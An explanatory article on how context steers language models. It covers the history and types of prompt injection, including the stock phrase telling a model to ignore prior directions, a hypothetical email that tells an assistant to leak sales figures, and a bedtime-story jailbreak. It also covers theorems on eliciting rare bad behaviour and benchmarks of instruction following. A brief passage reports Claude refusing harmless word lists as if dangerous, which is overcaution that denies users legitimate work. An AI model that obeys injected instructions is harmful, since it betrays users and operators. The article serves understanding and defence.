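# How far the content of its context controls a language model, and how injected text takes that control over

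## What is in a language model's context, and who writes it?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation of it. Coding tools, email assistants and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. A model's output depends on its weights, which are numbers set by training, and on its context, which is all the text the model reads before it produces its next piece of output. Few developers retrain a model for each job. Instead, they steer it by writing instructions and examples in its context. Other people's text also gets into the context, and some of those people try to steer the model themselves. Security researchers call these attempts prompt injection.

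### Tokens, weights and context

Before the model runs, a separate program cuts the text into tokens (common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks) and replaces each with an integer from a fixed vocabulary, which usually has between tens of thousands and a few hundred thousand entries. Given the tokens so far, x₁ to xₜ, the model computes a score z for every token v in that vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

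P(next token = v | x₁, …, xₜ) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_w exp(z_w / T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The temperature, T, is a setting that controls how widely the probability is spread: at low values nearly all of it goes to the top-scoring token, and at higher values other tokens get more. The program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until it draws a token that marks the end of the reply. Because the draw is random, the same context can produce different replies. Research on prompts and attacks therefore mostly reports rates, such as the share of attempts in which a model obeys an instruction or an attack succeeds.

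The weights define the function that turns a sequence into scores, and the context is the function's input. After the words "The capital of France is", a trained model gives "Paris" most of the probability. If those words follow a page from a novel in which the government has moved to Lyon, "Lyon" should gain probability, although the weights haven't changed. How much it gains depends on the weights, so credit for a single answer can't be cleanly split between weights and context. But an experimenter can keep the weights fixed, change the context and measure how much the output changes.

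An ordinary conversation does not change the model's weights. When an assistant "remembers" a user from last week, the application has typically saved some text and put it back into the context.

### From examples to instructions

Before 2020, developers who wanted a model to do a new task usually trained it further on labelled examples of that task. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers popularised another method with GPT-3. They put a few solved examples in the context, such as English words with their French translations, followed by an unsolved one for the model to complete. This method is called few-shot prompting. The resulting change in the model's behaviour is called in-context learning, although the model's weights do not change.

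The original GPT-3 was much worse at following instructions. It was a base model, trained only with pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. Given a question, a base model may well continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Developers therefore add a second stage, post-training. They train the model on conversations in which an assistant does what a person asks. Then they typically collect judgements about which of several replies is better and adjust the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. After post-training, the model is likely to respond to a request in its context by complying with it.

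Post-training changes which continuations are likely, but a chat model still continues a sequence of tokens, as it did before chat training. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, calls this second point the critical insight for understanding chat models.

### How an application builds the sequence

For example, a software company, the operator, might deploy a model as an email assistant with access to its customers' mailboxes. In the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, the company tells the model to summarise the inbox and never forward mail without asking. A customer, the user, asks for a summary of the morning's mail, which includes an email from a stranger. By the time the assistant answers, its context may contain all of the following.

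| Part of the context | In the email assistant | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The summarising job and the rule on forwarding | The operator |
| Tool descriptions | How to search, read and send mail | The operator, or whoever supplies the tool |
| Examples | Two sample summaries in the house style | Usually the operator |
| User message | The request for a summary | The user |
| Retrieved documents | A page of the customer's travel policy | Whoever wrote the files |
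| Tool output | The text of the new emails | Anyone who knows the address |
| Earlier replies | Yesterday's summary | The model |

The operator and the model's maker can be the same company. OpenAI, for example, writes the system messages for ChatGPT. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it promised never to use those messages to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity.

The application joins all these parts into one sequence, using special tokens called role markers to show where a message begins or ends and whose it is. The common roles are system, user and assistant, the last being the model itself. Every model family has its own markers. According to Hugging Face, the chat models Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B use different markers, although different teams made them from the same base model, and performance drops drastically with the wrong ones. Without the marker that opens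 the assistant's turn, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

A role marker is weak evidence of who wrote the text under it. Developers can write the opening words of a reply and have the model continue, a technique known as prefilling, so even text under the assistant's marker may come from someone other than the model. The marker for tool output shows only that a tool delivered the text, and if the tool reads an inbox, anyone could have written it.

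Tool output enters the context while the model is working on a task. On the first run, the assistant's context holds the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the user's request. The model cannot open a mailbox itself, so it produces a tool call, which is short text in an agreed format that names the tool and what to look for. The surrounding program recognises the call, runs the search, appends the emails to the sequence and runs the model again on the whole sequence. The model may then write the summary or call another tool. A model that calls tools in a loop like this to carry out a task is called an agent. The stranger's email enters during this loop, when the operator and the user have finished writing but the model is still acting.

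Retrieval often happens before the model runs. The program searches a collection for passages that resemble the user's request and adds the closest ones to the context, so that the model can answer from them. A search that ranks passages by similarity of meaning always returns something, relevant or not. In *Prompt injection* (2025), a series of posts from his weblog, the software developer Simon Willison describes a tool that answers questions from his own software documentation. When he asked it about the meaning of life, the search supplied a passage from the release notes in which a gerbil talks about its love of snacks, though nobody had chosen that passage for the model.

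However the parts of the context arrive, everything "gets glued together into a sequence of tokens", as Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. Model makers train their models to rank the sources, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, contains a "chain of command" for conflicting instructions. But the model learns this ranking, just as it learns to follow instructions at all, and the sequence itself has no barrier between commands and material to work on.

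### Prompt injection and its name

In 2022, developers were building products on GPT-3 by joining a fixed instruction to whatever the user typed. The prompt for a translation service could be one sentence asking for a French translation, followed by the user's text. That September, Riley Goodside published examples in which the text to be translated was an instruction to ignore the directions above it and output something else. GPT-3 followed that instruction, even when the developer's part of the prompt included a warning about such tricks.

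A day later, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection. In SQL injection, a program builds a database command by pasting in what a user typed, and an attacker types something that the database executes as part of the command. Sending the command and the user's data separately reliably prevents this. Willison hoped for a similar separation in language models, but wrote in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the architecture then in use.

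Willison popularized the term but was not the first to use it. On 13 May 2022, four months before Willison's own post, the Twitter user @himbodhisattva asked about "a prompt-injection attack" on services built around GPT-3. Willison (2025) has since credited that post with coining the term. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company had already reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, and it made its report public that September. In *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, an account from the security firm NCC Group, Selvi (2022) likewise places a private report by Jon Cefalu in May before Goodside's publication.

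Systematic tests followed within weeks. In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) took 35 application prompts from OpenAI's page of examples and attacked them with short handwritten inputs. They tried to make the model print a string of the attacker's choosing (goal hijacking) or reveal the developer's instructions (prompt leaking). With their best settings for an openly hateful string, goal hijacking succeeded in 58.6 percent of attempts on text-davinci-002, then among the most capable GPT-3 models. It succeeded in 70 percent with a harmless string. Prompt leaking succeeded in at most 23.6 percent.

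Hijacking attempts succeeded only 13.8 percent of the time against text-ada-001, the weakest model in the test. Perez and Ribeiro took this as a sign that more capable models are more vulnerable. The trend was not smooth (text-curie-001 resisted better than the smaller text-babbage-001), but models that follow instructions better plausibly also follow an attacker's instructions better. Those models took a single block of text without roles, so the percentages are a poor guide to present systems, but they do show that the first attacks required little skill. Perez and Ribeiro's paper was not the first academic one on the subject, since Willison's September post had already linked to a preprint by Preamble.

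### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In all these early cases the attacker was the person typing. This is called direct prompt injection, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions. With the email assistant, the customer would tell the model that the rule on forwarding no longer applies. The attack targets the operator's rule, and the damage may be slight if the customer owns the mailbox.

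In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which a third party with no access to the application plants instructions in content that the model will read while working for someone else. Suppose the stranger's email contains an enquiry about an invoice, followed by a paragraph that tells any AI assistant processing it to send the customer's latest sales figures to an outside address. When the customer asks for a summary, the program fetches the email and adds it to the context, including that paragraph. If the model follows the instruction, the sales figures leak even though the customer typed nothing unusual and may never have opened the email.

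Greshake and colleagues call email an active route because the attacker sends the text straight to the target. In passive routes, the attacker places the text on a web page, in a social media post or in a code repository and waits for a search to retrieve it. The text can be invisible to people. The researchers hid instructions on a web page, and Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser, changed its behaviour after reading them. Attackers can also trick users into pasting the text themselves. The text then arrives under the user's marker even though an outsider wrote it.

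A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model produce what its training or its maker's rules forbid. If the customer wraps a request for a napalm recipe in a bedtime story, the attack doesn't involve the operator's rule on forwarding mail, and the customer could try the same trick on the bare model with no system prompt. In a March 2024 post in the same series, Willison wrote that prompt injection requires an application that joins trusted text to untrusted text, while jailbreaking targets the model's safety training. Many chat products put some of their safety rules in the system prompt, and a user who gets the model to break one of those rules has done both. An outsider's email could also carry a jailbreak.

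People often use these terms more loosely than defined here. IBM's *How AI can be hacked with prompt injection* reports that NIST, the US standards body, defines direct injection as a user entering a prompt that causes unintended or unauthorised actions, which covers most jailbreaks. According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, the widely used security catalogues from OWASP and MITRE both list jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. An attack success rate for "prompt injection" can therefore measure quite different things in different publications.

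The difference matters to anyone buying protection. As Willison pointed out, a filter trained on known jailbreaks may catch the napalm story but let through a plainly worded request to forward the sales figures. That request contains nothing forbidden, and it would be an ordinary task if it came from the customer.

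## How far can a prompt move a model's output in principle?

The attacks that Perez and Ribeiro tried in 2022 were short and handwritten. A much better prompt may exist for any given purpose, and theorists have tried to work out what such a prompt could do. Some use control theory, the branch of engineering mathematics that studies which states a machine can reach from its current one, given the inputs its operator may apply. Others use probability theory and treat a prompt as evidence that raises or lowers the weight of behaviours the model learned in training.

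### Reachable outputs

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model as a dynamical system, meaning a system whose state changes step by step according to a rule. The state is the token sequence so far. At each step, either the controller appends a token or the model samples one and appends it. The output is the last few tokens of the sequence.

Suppose the context consists of a fixed text x₀, which the controller can't change, and a prompt u, which the controller can choose freely. An output y is reachable from x₀ if some u makes the model generate y. Simply writing y into the sequence doesn't count. The reachable output set contains all such outputs, and Rᵏ(x₀) is the subset reachable with prompts of at most k tokens. Bhargava and colleagues remove randomness by setting the temperature to zero, so the model always picks the highest-scoring token.

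A model would be fully controllable if every output were reachable from every fixed text. There are far too many sequences to check that, so they use a statistical version. Given a dataset of pairs (x₀, y), a model is k-ε controllable on that dataset if

Pr[ y ∉ Rᵏ(x₀) ] ≤ ε

The probability that no prompt of k tokens can reach a pair drawn at random from the dataset is at most ε. The result depends on the dataset, so a model has no single controllability score.

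They also prove a limit on how far a prompt can change the output of self-attention, the operation through which each position in the sequence takes in information from the others. The model represents every token as a vector, and self-attention computes a weighted average of such vectors. Part of the result comes from the fixed text and part from the prompt. If the fixed text pulls the result away from the target, the prompt's part has to cancel that pull. But each prompt token can contribute only up to a maximum, which depends on the model's weights, the fixed text and the size of the token vectors. If the pull is larger than k times this maximum, no prompt of k tokens can reach the target. The theorem covers a single attention layer, whereas a real model stacks dozens with other operations in between, so it doesn't give a limit for any complete model.

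### What ten tokens can do

Bhargava and colleagues tested complete models using Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, three openly available models whose names give their size in billions of weights. They took fixed texts from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each text, they chose a target token and searched for a prompt that, when placed before the text, made the model output that token next. They used their own greedy search for prompts of up to three tokens. For prompts of four to ten tokens, they used greedy coordinate gradient, which other researchers had invented to generate jailbreaks. This method uses the model's weights to estimate which token swaps would help, then tests them.

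| Target token | Share reached with at most 10 prompt tokens |
|---|---|
| The token that came next in the article | At least 97% on all three models |
| One of the 75 tokens the model rated likeliest | At least 85% on all three models |
| A token drawn evenly from the whole ranking, likeliest to least likely | 46% on Falcon-7b |

The 97 percent figure overstates the prompt's effect, because a language model often predicts the true next token without an added prompt. The evenly drawn targets are a better test. The search failed on more than half of them, but where it succeeded, the length of the prompt had little to do with how unlikely the token was at the start. Some of the least likely tokens in the vocabulary became the most likely after four or fewer prompt tokens. So a developer who almost never sees a model produce some output in ordinary use can conclude little about whether a chosen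 prompt could produce it.

All these percentages are lower bounds, since a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists. The prompt came before the fixed text, as a system prompt does. An attacker's text, such as a stranger's email, arrives after the operator's instructions, so the experiment matches the operator's position more closely than the attacker's.

Earlier that year, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) had asked a narrower question in *Taming AI Bots*. They consider only meaningful sentences, defined as anything that can be assembled from segments of text on the internet. They call a model well trained if every sentence it produces with more than some threshold probability is meaningful. Because a sufficiently random sampler can occasionally produce any sentence, they require that a user be able to choose an input after which the model almost certainly expresses the desired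 meaning. They prove a necessary condition and a sufficient condition for this kind of control, and argue that trained chatbots meet them. That argument rests on an unproven postulate, roughly that each meaning the model can express has an input meaning that leads to it.

Soatto and colleagues exclude gibberish inputs because a model's response to them is unpredictable. Bhargava and colleagues object that this makes the theory hard to use. An attacker can type whatever works, and optimised prompts are often strings that no person would write. Soatto and colleagues' narrower theory fits ordinary conversation better. It also gives some reason for hope, because whoever designs the sampling process can steer the model too, which they compare to a robot planning its path around obstacles.

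### Bringing back a rare behaviour

Neither theory explains why so few words should have so much leverage. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation. A model that has learned from both courteous and abusive writers can continue a text in either manner. Suppose its probability for any text s is a weighted sum of an ill-behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

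P(s) = α P₋(s) + (1 − α) P₊(s)

Here α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before the model has read anything. Training for good behaviour makes α small. Once the model has read a prompt s, Bayes' rule gives the new weights, and their ratio is

new odds = α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

The first factor is the prior odds. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the prompt is under the ill-behaved part than under the well-behaved one. Each further sentence multiplies the odds by a ratio of its own. Take a behaviour with prior odds of one to a million, and a prompt in which every sentence is ten times as probable under the ill-behaved part:

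| Sentences read | Odds of the ill-behaved part | Its share of the next sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| 3 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 6 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The model hardly changes for several sentences, then changes sharply within the next two or three. Further training that makes the behaviour a thousand times rarer, lowering its prior odds to one to a billion, delays the sharp change by only three sentences.

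Wolf and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They give every sentence a behaviour score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good). The ill-behaved part must have an average score of at most γ, a negative number, whatever prompt it has read. Text drawn from it must also favour it over the well-behaved part by at least β per sentence on average, measured as the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. If α is above zero, then for any margin ε there is a prompt after which the whole model's expected score is below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

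(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

In the example, β is ln 10, or about 2.3. For a margin of 0.1, the formula gives 7.6, so eight sentences are enough to bring the model's score within 0.1 of the ill-behaved part's worst guaranteed score.

Further theorems show that some common precautions force the attacker to write more but don't make the attack impossible. Standing instructions that encourage good behaviour lengthen the required prompt roughly in proportion to their own length, because the attacker has to outweigh them. A model's refusals in a conversation count as evidence for the well-behaved part, so an attacker who starts timidly needs more text in total. Generating n replies and showing only the best-behaved one adds ln(n)/β sentences, or two more in the example when n is a hundred. An operator's steering works through the same multiplication, in the other direction.

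Wolf and colleagues also tried the construction on Llama 2 13B chat, which Meta released in 2023. Nobody can extract the two parts from a real model, so they trained a copy of it to show the unwanted side of a personality trait and fed the copy's text to the original. The original took on the unwanted behaviour after about three sentences, and an aligning prompt delayed this by about one sentence. Across the models and behaviours they examined, they estimated ln(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. If those estimates are even roughly right, a single sentence multiplied the odds by 150 or more, compared with ten in the example. β appeared to be about five times smaller before chat training, which led them to conjecture that training against a behaviour makes it rarer but also easier to single out.

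### Do trained models behave like mixtures?

Any distribution can be split into two parts, but the theorem requires the ill-behaved part to stay ill-behaved after every possible prompt, which is harder to satisfy. This condition fails if, for example, training has taught a model to refuse whenever its context fills up with abuse, and even the part that produces abuse tends to follow it with a refusal. The theorem also requires α to be above zero, so it doesn't apply if training has removed a behaviour altogether. For large models, nobody knows how to check either condition directly.

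*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) provides indirect evidence. They used Bayes' rule to derive a curve for how a behaviour's probability should rise as examples of it accumulate in the context. They then trained small models on synthetic text from five known sources. When they fitted the curve to the first 5 percent of the measurements, it predicted the remaining 95 percent better than three rival formulas did, although a logistic curve fitted the complete data slightly better. In Llama 3.1 8B, post-training had lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour but had not made that behaviour harder to bring back with examples, as Wolf and colleagues' account predicts.

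Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) conclude the opposite in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, rejecting the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. They tested the martingale property, which every Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data carries no information. If such a learner puts the chance of heads at 70 percent and then simulates further coin flips from its own forecasts, its forecast will change along the way but stay at 70 percent on average. The language models they tested violated this property, and the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more data as Bayesian learning requires.

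Both findings can be true, because a formula can fit the average curve well even when a model breaks the rules of probability from one step to the next. The mixture model is then a reasonable guide to the shape of the effect (slow at first, then sudden), but a poor basis for predicting that an attack needs eight sentences or that a safeguard adds three to that number.

The Bayesian picture also implies limits on prompting. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to predict flips of coins whose bias varied at random. A suitable prefix could make a network predict almost as well as possible for a coin that lands heads 20 percent of the time, since training had included such coins. No prefix they tried made a network predict as if the bias were either 20 or 80 percent with equal chances, but adjusting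 the weights did. Evidence for one bias is evidence against the other, so a long prefix tends to settle on a single value. The theory also implies that prompting will fall short when a task needs behaviour unlike anything the model learned in training. A prompt can only select among abilities that the weights already support, and this limits attackers as well as developers. Genewein and colleagues admit, though, that it is hard to say what would count as new for a large model trained on much of the internet.

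### From one token to a long output

Bhargava and colleagues controlled a single output token. Longer outputs are harder to control because the number of possible outputs grows with their length, while each prompt leads to exactly one output at temperature zero. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vᵏ prompts of k tokens and Vⁿ outputs of n tokens, so the prompts can reach at most a fraction Vᵏ⁻ⁿ of the outputs. For Falcon's vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, ten-token prompts can reach at most one in 65,536 of the possible eleven-token outputs.

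In practice, each input token gives an attacker less control over the output. Fort (2023) found in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* that an attacker had to replace about eight input tokens to dictate one output token in a model with 70 million weights. By instead changing the model's internal vectors for a single input token, Fort could in some cases dictate about a hundred output tokens.

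*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) extends the count to soft prompts, which replace tokens with freely chosen vectors that can carry far more information. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the number of soft prompts of a given length is still finite. The maximum length of output that a prompt can reliably dictate therefore grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length, and the share of longer outputs that can be reached falls exponentially. In tests on four families of small open models, success stayed high up to a certain output length and then collapsed. For the model reported in most detail, that length grew almost exactly in line with the number of vectors, and it was greater for passages from books than for random strings. The best version of the paper's formula overestimated the growth rate by a factor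 of about 5 to 11.

These limits concern exact wording, which matters to a developer who needs a long text reproduced verbatim. The stranger who wants the email assistant to forward the sales figures can succeed with any of many differently worded outputs. A short prompt may also be enough to sustain a behaviour over a long output. In the mixture model, the text already written is evidence about what comes next, so an ill-behaved first sentence makes an ill-behaved second sentence more likely.

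### Finding the prompt

The theorems so far establish only whether a suitable prompt exists, not how to write it. Bhargava and colleagues' search needs access to the model's weights and must be rerun for every target, and Wolf and colleagues needed a specially trained copy of the model. The best prompt can be surprising even in the toy setting of *Why is prompting hard?*, a 2025 paper on prompts for predictors of binary sequences. If a network should predict a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, another sequence can work better than the natural choice, a run of flips with 70 percent heads. The best prompt depends on the network's training data, and users of commercial models rarely know what their model was trained on.

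In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) measured what ordinary requests achieve. They distinguish reachability, which concerns one starting context, from controllability, which requires the same outcomes to be reachable from every starting context, or in practice from most. Their method samples requests at random and records the results. If there are ten possible outcomes, 104 samples are enough to be 95 percent sure of having seen every outcome that occurs at least one time in twenty. An outcome that never appears in those samples is practically out of reach for that kind of request, which a failed search could not establish. The guarantee does not extend to other kinds of request.

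In the main test, a simulated user asked three small chat models for a story with a given level of formality between 0 and 1. After each attempt, the user reported the story's score and asked again, for up to five turns. With plain requests, no model could reach the whole formality range from at least 90 percent of the conversation openings. With five examples in the first request, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did so by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still did not. The models also tended to overshoot. After feedback that a story was too formal, they often made the next one far too casual.

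Getting a model to a level with any prompt that works is also easier than getting it there by asking for that level. Larger versions of Qwen covered more of the range, but with a single plain request, even the 14-billion-weight version missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing. On other tasks, such as producing an even or odd number or a string of a given length, Gemma3-4B was almost perfectly accurate. Cheng and colleagues conclude that control is fragile and has to be measured task by task. The models they tested were newer than those of 2023 but still small, so the figures may understate what the best current models can do.

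The gap between the two kinds of result favours the attacker. An operator needs a prompt that works for nearly every user and document, whereas an attacker needs only one that works in the case at hand and can spend a long time searching for it. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) argue in *Controllable AI* that training alone can't close the gap, because no developer can list in advance every context a model will meet. They propose adding a separate feedback controller that would measure what the model is doing and correct its internal state during generation, as an autopilot corrects an aircraft without a full theory of the air around it.

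## How reliably does a model follow its instructions when nobody attacks it?

A model can fail to follow an operator's instructions even when nobody attacks it. The email assistant may write five sentences when its system prompt allows three, or lose track of a request that the customer explained over several messages. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviews 287 papers on system-level instructions and finds contradictory claims about what such instructions achieve. Some of the disagreement may be due to what researchers count, because a model that follows nearly every instruction can still break at least one in most of its responses.

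### Following every instruction at once

Suppose a system prompt contains 20 instructions and the model follows each of them in 98 percent of its responses. If the failures are independent, so that breaking one instruction makes breaking another neither more nor less likely, the chance that a response follows all 20 is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

A third of the responses break at least one instruction, although the average is only 0.4 broken instructions per response. For 95 percent of responses to follow every instruction, the model would need to follow each one about 99.7 percent of the time.

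The calculation also assumes that a model follows an instruction as reliably in a long list as in a short one, which is too optimistic. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write a short essay while obeying between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules were always present and covered the word count, the number of paragraphs, the first word, the closing sentence and exclamation marks. The others required or banned particular words, and a program checked them all. Claude Sonnet 5 did best with 10 rules, but its results fell quickly as the list grew:

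| Rules | Essays that obeyed all of them | Rate per rule, if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 99.4% |
| 20 | 75% | 98.6% |
| 40 | 24% | 96.5% |
| 80 | 0% | – |

If the rate per rule had stayed at 99.4 percent, the model would have obeyed all 40 rules in 77 percent of its essays. The rate for any given rule probably declines more steeply than the last column shows, because rules about single words are easier and make up more of the longer lists. With 80 rules, none of the five models obeyed every rule in more than 2 percent of its essays.

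*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki et al., 2025) found the same kind of decline with at most ten instructions, all chosen to be compatible. A curve fitted to results for up to nine instructions predicted the success rate for ten with an average error of three percentage points, so an operator needn't test every combination. A program should do the checking where possible, because GPT-4o, acting as the judge, passed 82 percent of responses to five instructions when only 57 percent followed all five.

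The limit is much lower for harder instructions. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between one and twelve constraints from a pool of 36 types, such as avoiding a letter throughout or making each sentence longer than the last. Given only one constraint, the models failed to satisfy it almost 30 percent of the time. By three constraints, 12 of the 15 models satisfied all of them in fewer than half of their responses. GPT-5.5, the strongest, fell below half at seven. Adding constraints most reduced compliance with those that a model must track throughout its response, such as a limit on word length. It had little effect on compliance with constraints that required a particular word or a JSON structure (a data format that programs read).

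Newer versions did much better on this test. GPT-5.2 had fallen below half at two constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 fell below half at three, and Claude Opus 4.7 at six.

### When failures are not independent

If the model in the first example broke all 20 instructions in the same 2 percent of responses, perhaps by ignoring the system prompt altogether, the other 98 percent would be perfect. If no response contained more than one failure, 40 percent would contain one failure each and 60 percent would be perfect. The share of perfect responses must therefore lie between 60 and 98 percent, and the 67 percent expected from independent failures is near the bottom of that range. The operator would get many more perfect responses if the failures were clustered than if they were independent.

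Vasileva found that failing one constraint had little relation to failing another. The correlation between failures on two constraints averaged 0.067, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always fail together. The few pairs with correlations around 0.5 depended on the same feature of the text. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences also tends to fail an acrostic, in which the opening letters must spell a word.

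A model that fails a particular set of constraints is likely to fail it again. When three models had five tries at each set, their success rates rose by at most 22 to 24 percentage points, whereas independent tries would have added 51 to 54. Telling models to plan first did not help, but having GPT-5.5 check and revise its response let it handle one more constraint.

Multiplying an average taken across models also gives a poor estimate of how often a response satisfies every constraint. With eight constraints, the 15 models satisfied 41 percent of the individual constraints and all eight in 5.7 percent of responses, but raising 0.41 to the eighth power gives less than 0.1 percent. The gap probably arises because the average mixes strong models with weak ones and easy constraints with hard ones, and the strong models and easy sets account for nearly all the perfect responses. An operator needs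 the rates for the model and instructions in use.

Instructions can also interfere with each other. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) drew lists at random from 22 instructions and did not remove contradictory combinations, reasoning that nobody screens real prompts for them either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 96 percent of instructions given singly and 60 percent of those in lists of 20. GPT-5-mini fell from 96 to 20 percent. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because 15 of the 231 possible pairs are contradictory and a list of 20 contains about 12 of them on average.

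Given a list of eight instructions, GPT-5-mini followed one to return valid JSON and so broke four others, including instructions to add a heading and write only in lowercase. It did not warn that anything was missing. Among pairs of instructions that a model could satisfy, Anand and Chattaraj estimate that about 12 percent genuinely conflict, although their confidence interval runs from 4.6 to 11.6 percent. Such conflicts lower the success rates of individual instructions, so a 98 percent rate measured on each instruction alone no longer applies when instructions are combined.

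In a further test, a model rewrote each list once, merging overlaps and stating which instruction should take priority when two conflict. This raised GPT-5-mini's rate by 11 percentage points on lists of eight or more instructions but made no reliable difference to Sonnet 4.6, so operators of cheaper models may gain more from tidying their prompts.

### From 500 keywords to 5,000

The limit on how many instructions a model can follow at once has risen most for the simplest kind of instruction. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a test in which a model must write a business report that includes up to 500 given words. The best of the 20 models tested included 68 percent of the words when given all 500, and the models tended to favour words near the start of the list.

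Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI applications, repeated the test in May 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026). The newest models included all 500 words, so the company had to lengthen the list. GPT-5.5 still included 99 percent of the words when the list reached 5,000, although its score dipped at 4,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of the 5,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000.

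At these lengths, the models often failed in ways other than leaving words out. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote almost no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and wrote that the request was impractical. Claude refused some lists, apparently because a few harmless words together looked like a dangerous request.

These results are compatible with the collapse at 80 rules in Eliav's essays. A required word has to appear only once, and a report can grow to fit it, whereas Eliav's essays had to stay within a fixed length and avoid banned words throughout. Arize warns that its test doesn't prove that models follow other kinds of instruction equally well. An operator can now safely give a strong model a long list of items to include, but should be more cautious with a long list of restrictions on the whole response.

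### Wording, format and placement

The format of a prompt usually has little effect on recent models, though it mattered more for some earlier ones. Sclar and colleagues (2024), whose work Eliav reviews, found that changing only spacing, separators and capital letters could move accuracy by up to 76 percentage points on some models. Eliav presented the same rules as plain text, as prose, as a table and in Markdown, a simple notation for headings and bullet points. For four of the five models, choosing Markdown over plain text usually changed the share of rules obeyed by about two points or less, and neither format was consistently better. The fifth, a Qwen model with 35 billion weights, did better with plain text, by 4.8 points when given 160 rules.

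In one large exception, the share of 40 rules that Gemini 3.5 Flash obeyed was 18 points lower when they came as prose than when they came as plain text. In many of the failed cases, the model output a fragment of its hidden checking instead of the essay. Moving 160 rules from the system prompt to the user message raised the share that Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed by 6.6 points and lowered Gemini's by 8.7. Advice about the best format therefore doesn't carry over from one model to another. The older and newer tests used different tasks, so comparing them doesn't give an exact measure of progress.

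Changing what an instruction emphasises has larger effects and shifts behaviour in a predictable direction. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) kept the inputs fixed and varied what the model should look for when judging (the frame), which evidence it should attend to (salience), and what kind of problem it should take the task to be (construal).

The framing of the instruction had the most direct effect. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An instruction that emphasised contradiction raised the share of real contradictions that Mistral-7B identified from 19 to 45 percent, and Qwen3-4B's share from 81 to 97 percent. Across four wordings of the instruction, Qwen3-4B changed its answer on 24 percent of the examples, and the smaller SmolLM2-1.7B did so on 57 percent.

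Changes in salience worked too, but they made some judgements less accurate. When Kim and colleagues told Mistral-7B to concentrate on evidence against a claim, the share of refuted claims it recognised rose from 11 to 30 percent, but the share of supported claims it recognised fell from 71 to 38 percent. Changes in construal had little effect. Mistral-7B scored the same on questions that needed several facts whether the prompt asked for a direct answer, a chain of linked facts or a comparison. These tests used small models and a handful of handwritten prompts, but they suggest that an operator can shift a model's standard of judgement with a sentence more easily than its way of working through a problem.

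### A task explained over several messages

People rarely state everything they want in one message. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete tasks, including programming exercises and school arithmetic, into pieces. One problem was to work out how long a boy would need to make 60 snowballs if he made 20 an hour and two melted every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asked how long it would take until the boy was ready, then supplied the other facts one message at a time.

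All 15 models did worse on every task when the information came in pieces over several messages. Their scores fell by an average of 39 percent relative to the complete versions. Models that received all the pieces in one message kept 95 percent of their original score, so the loss came almost entirely from spreading the information out and hardly at all from rewording it. Splitting a task across just two messages was enough to lower scores.

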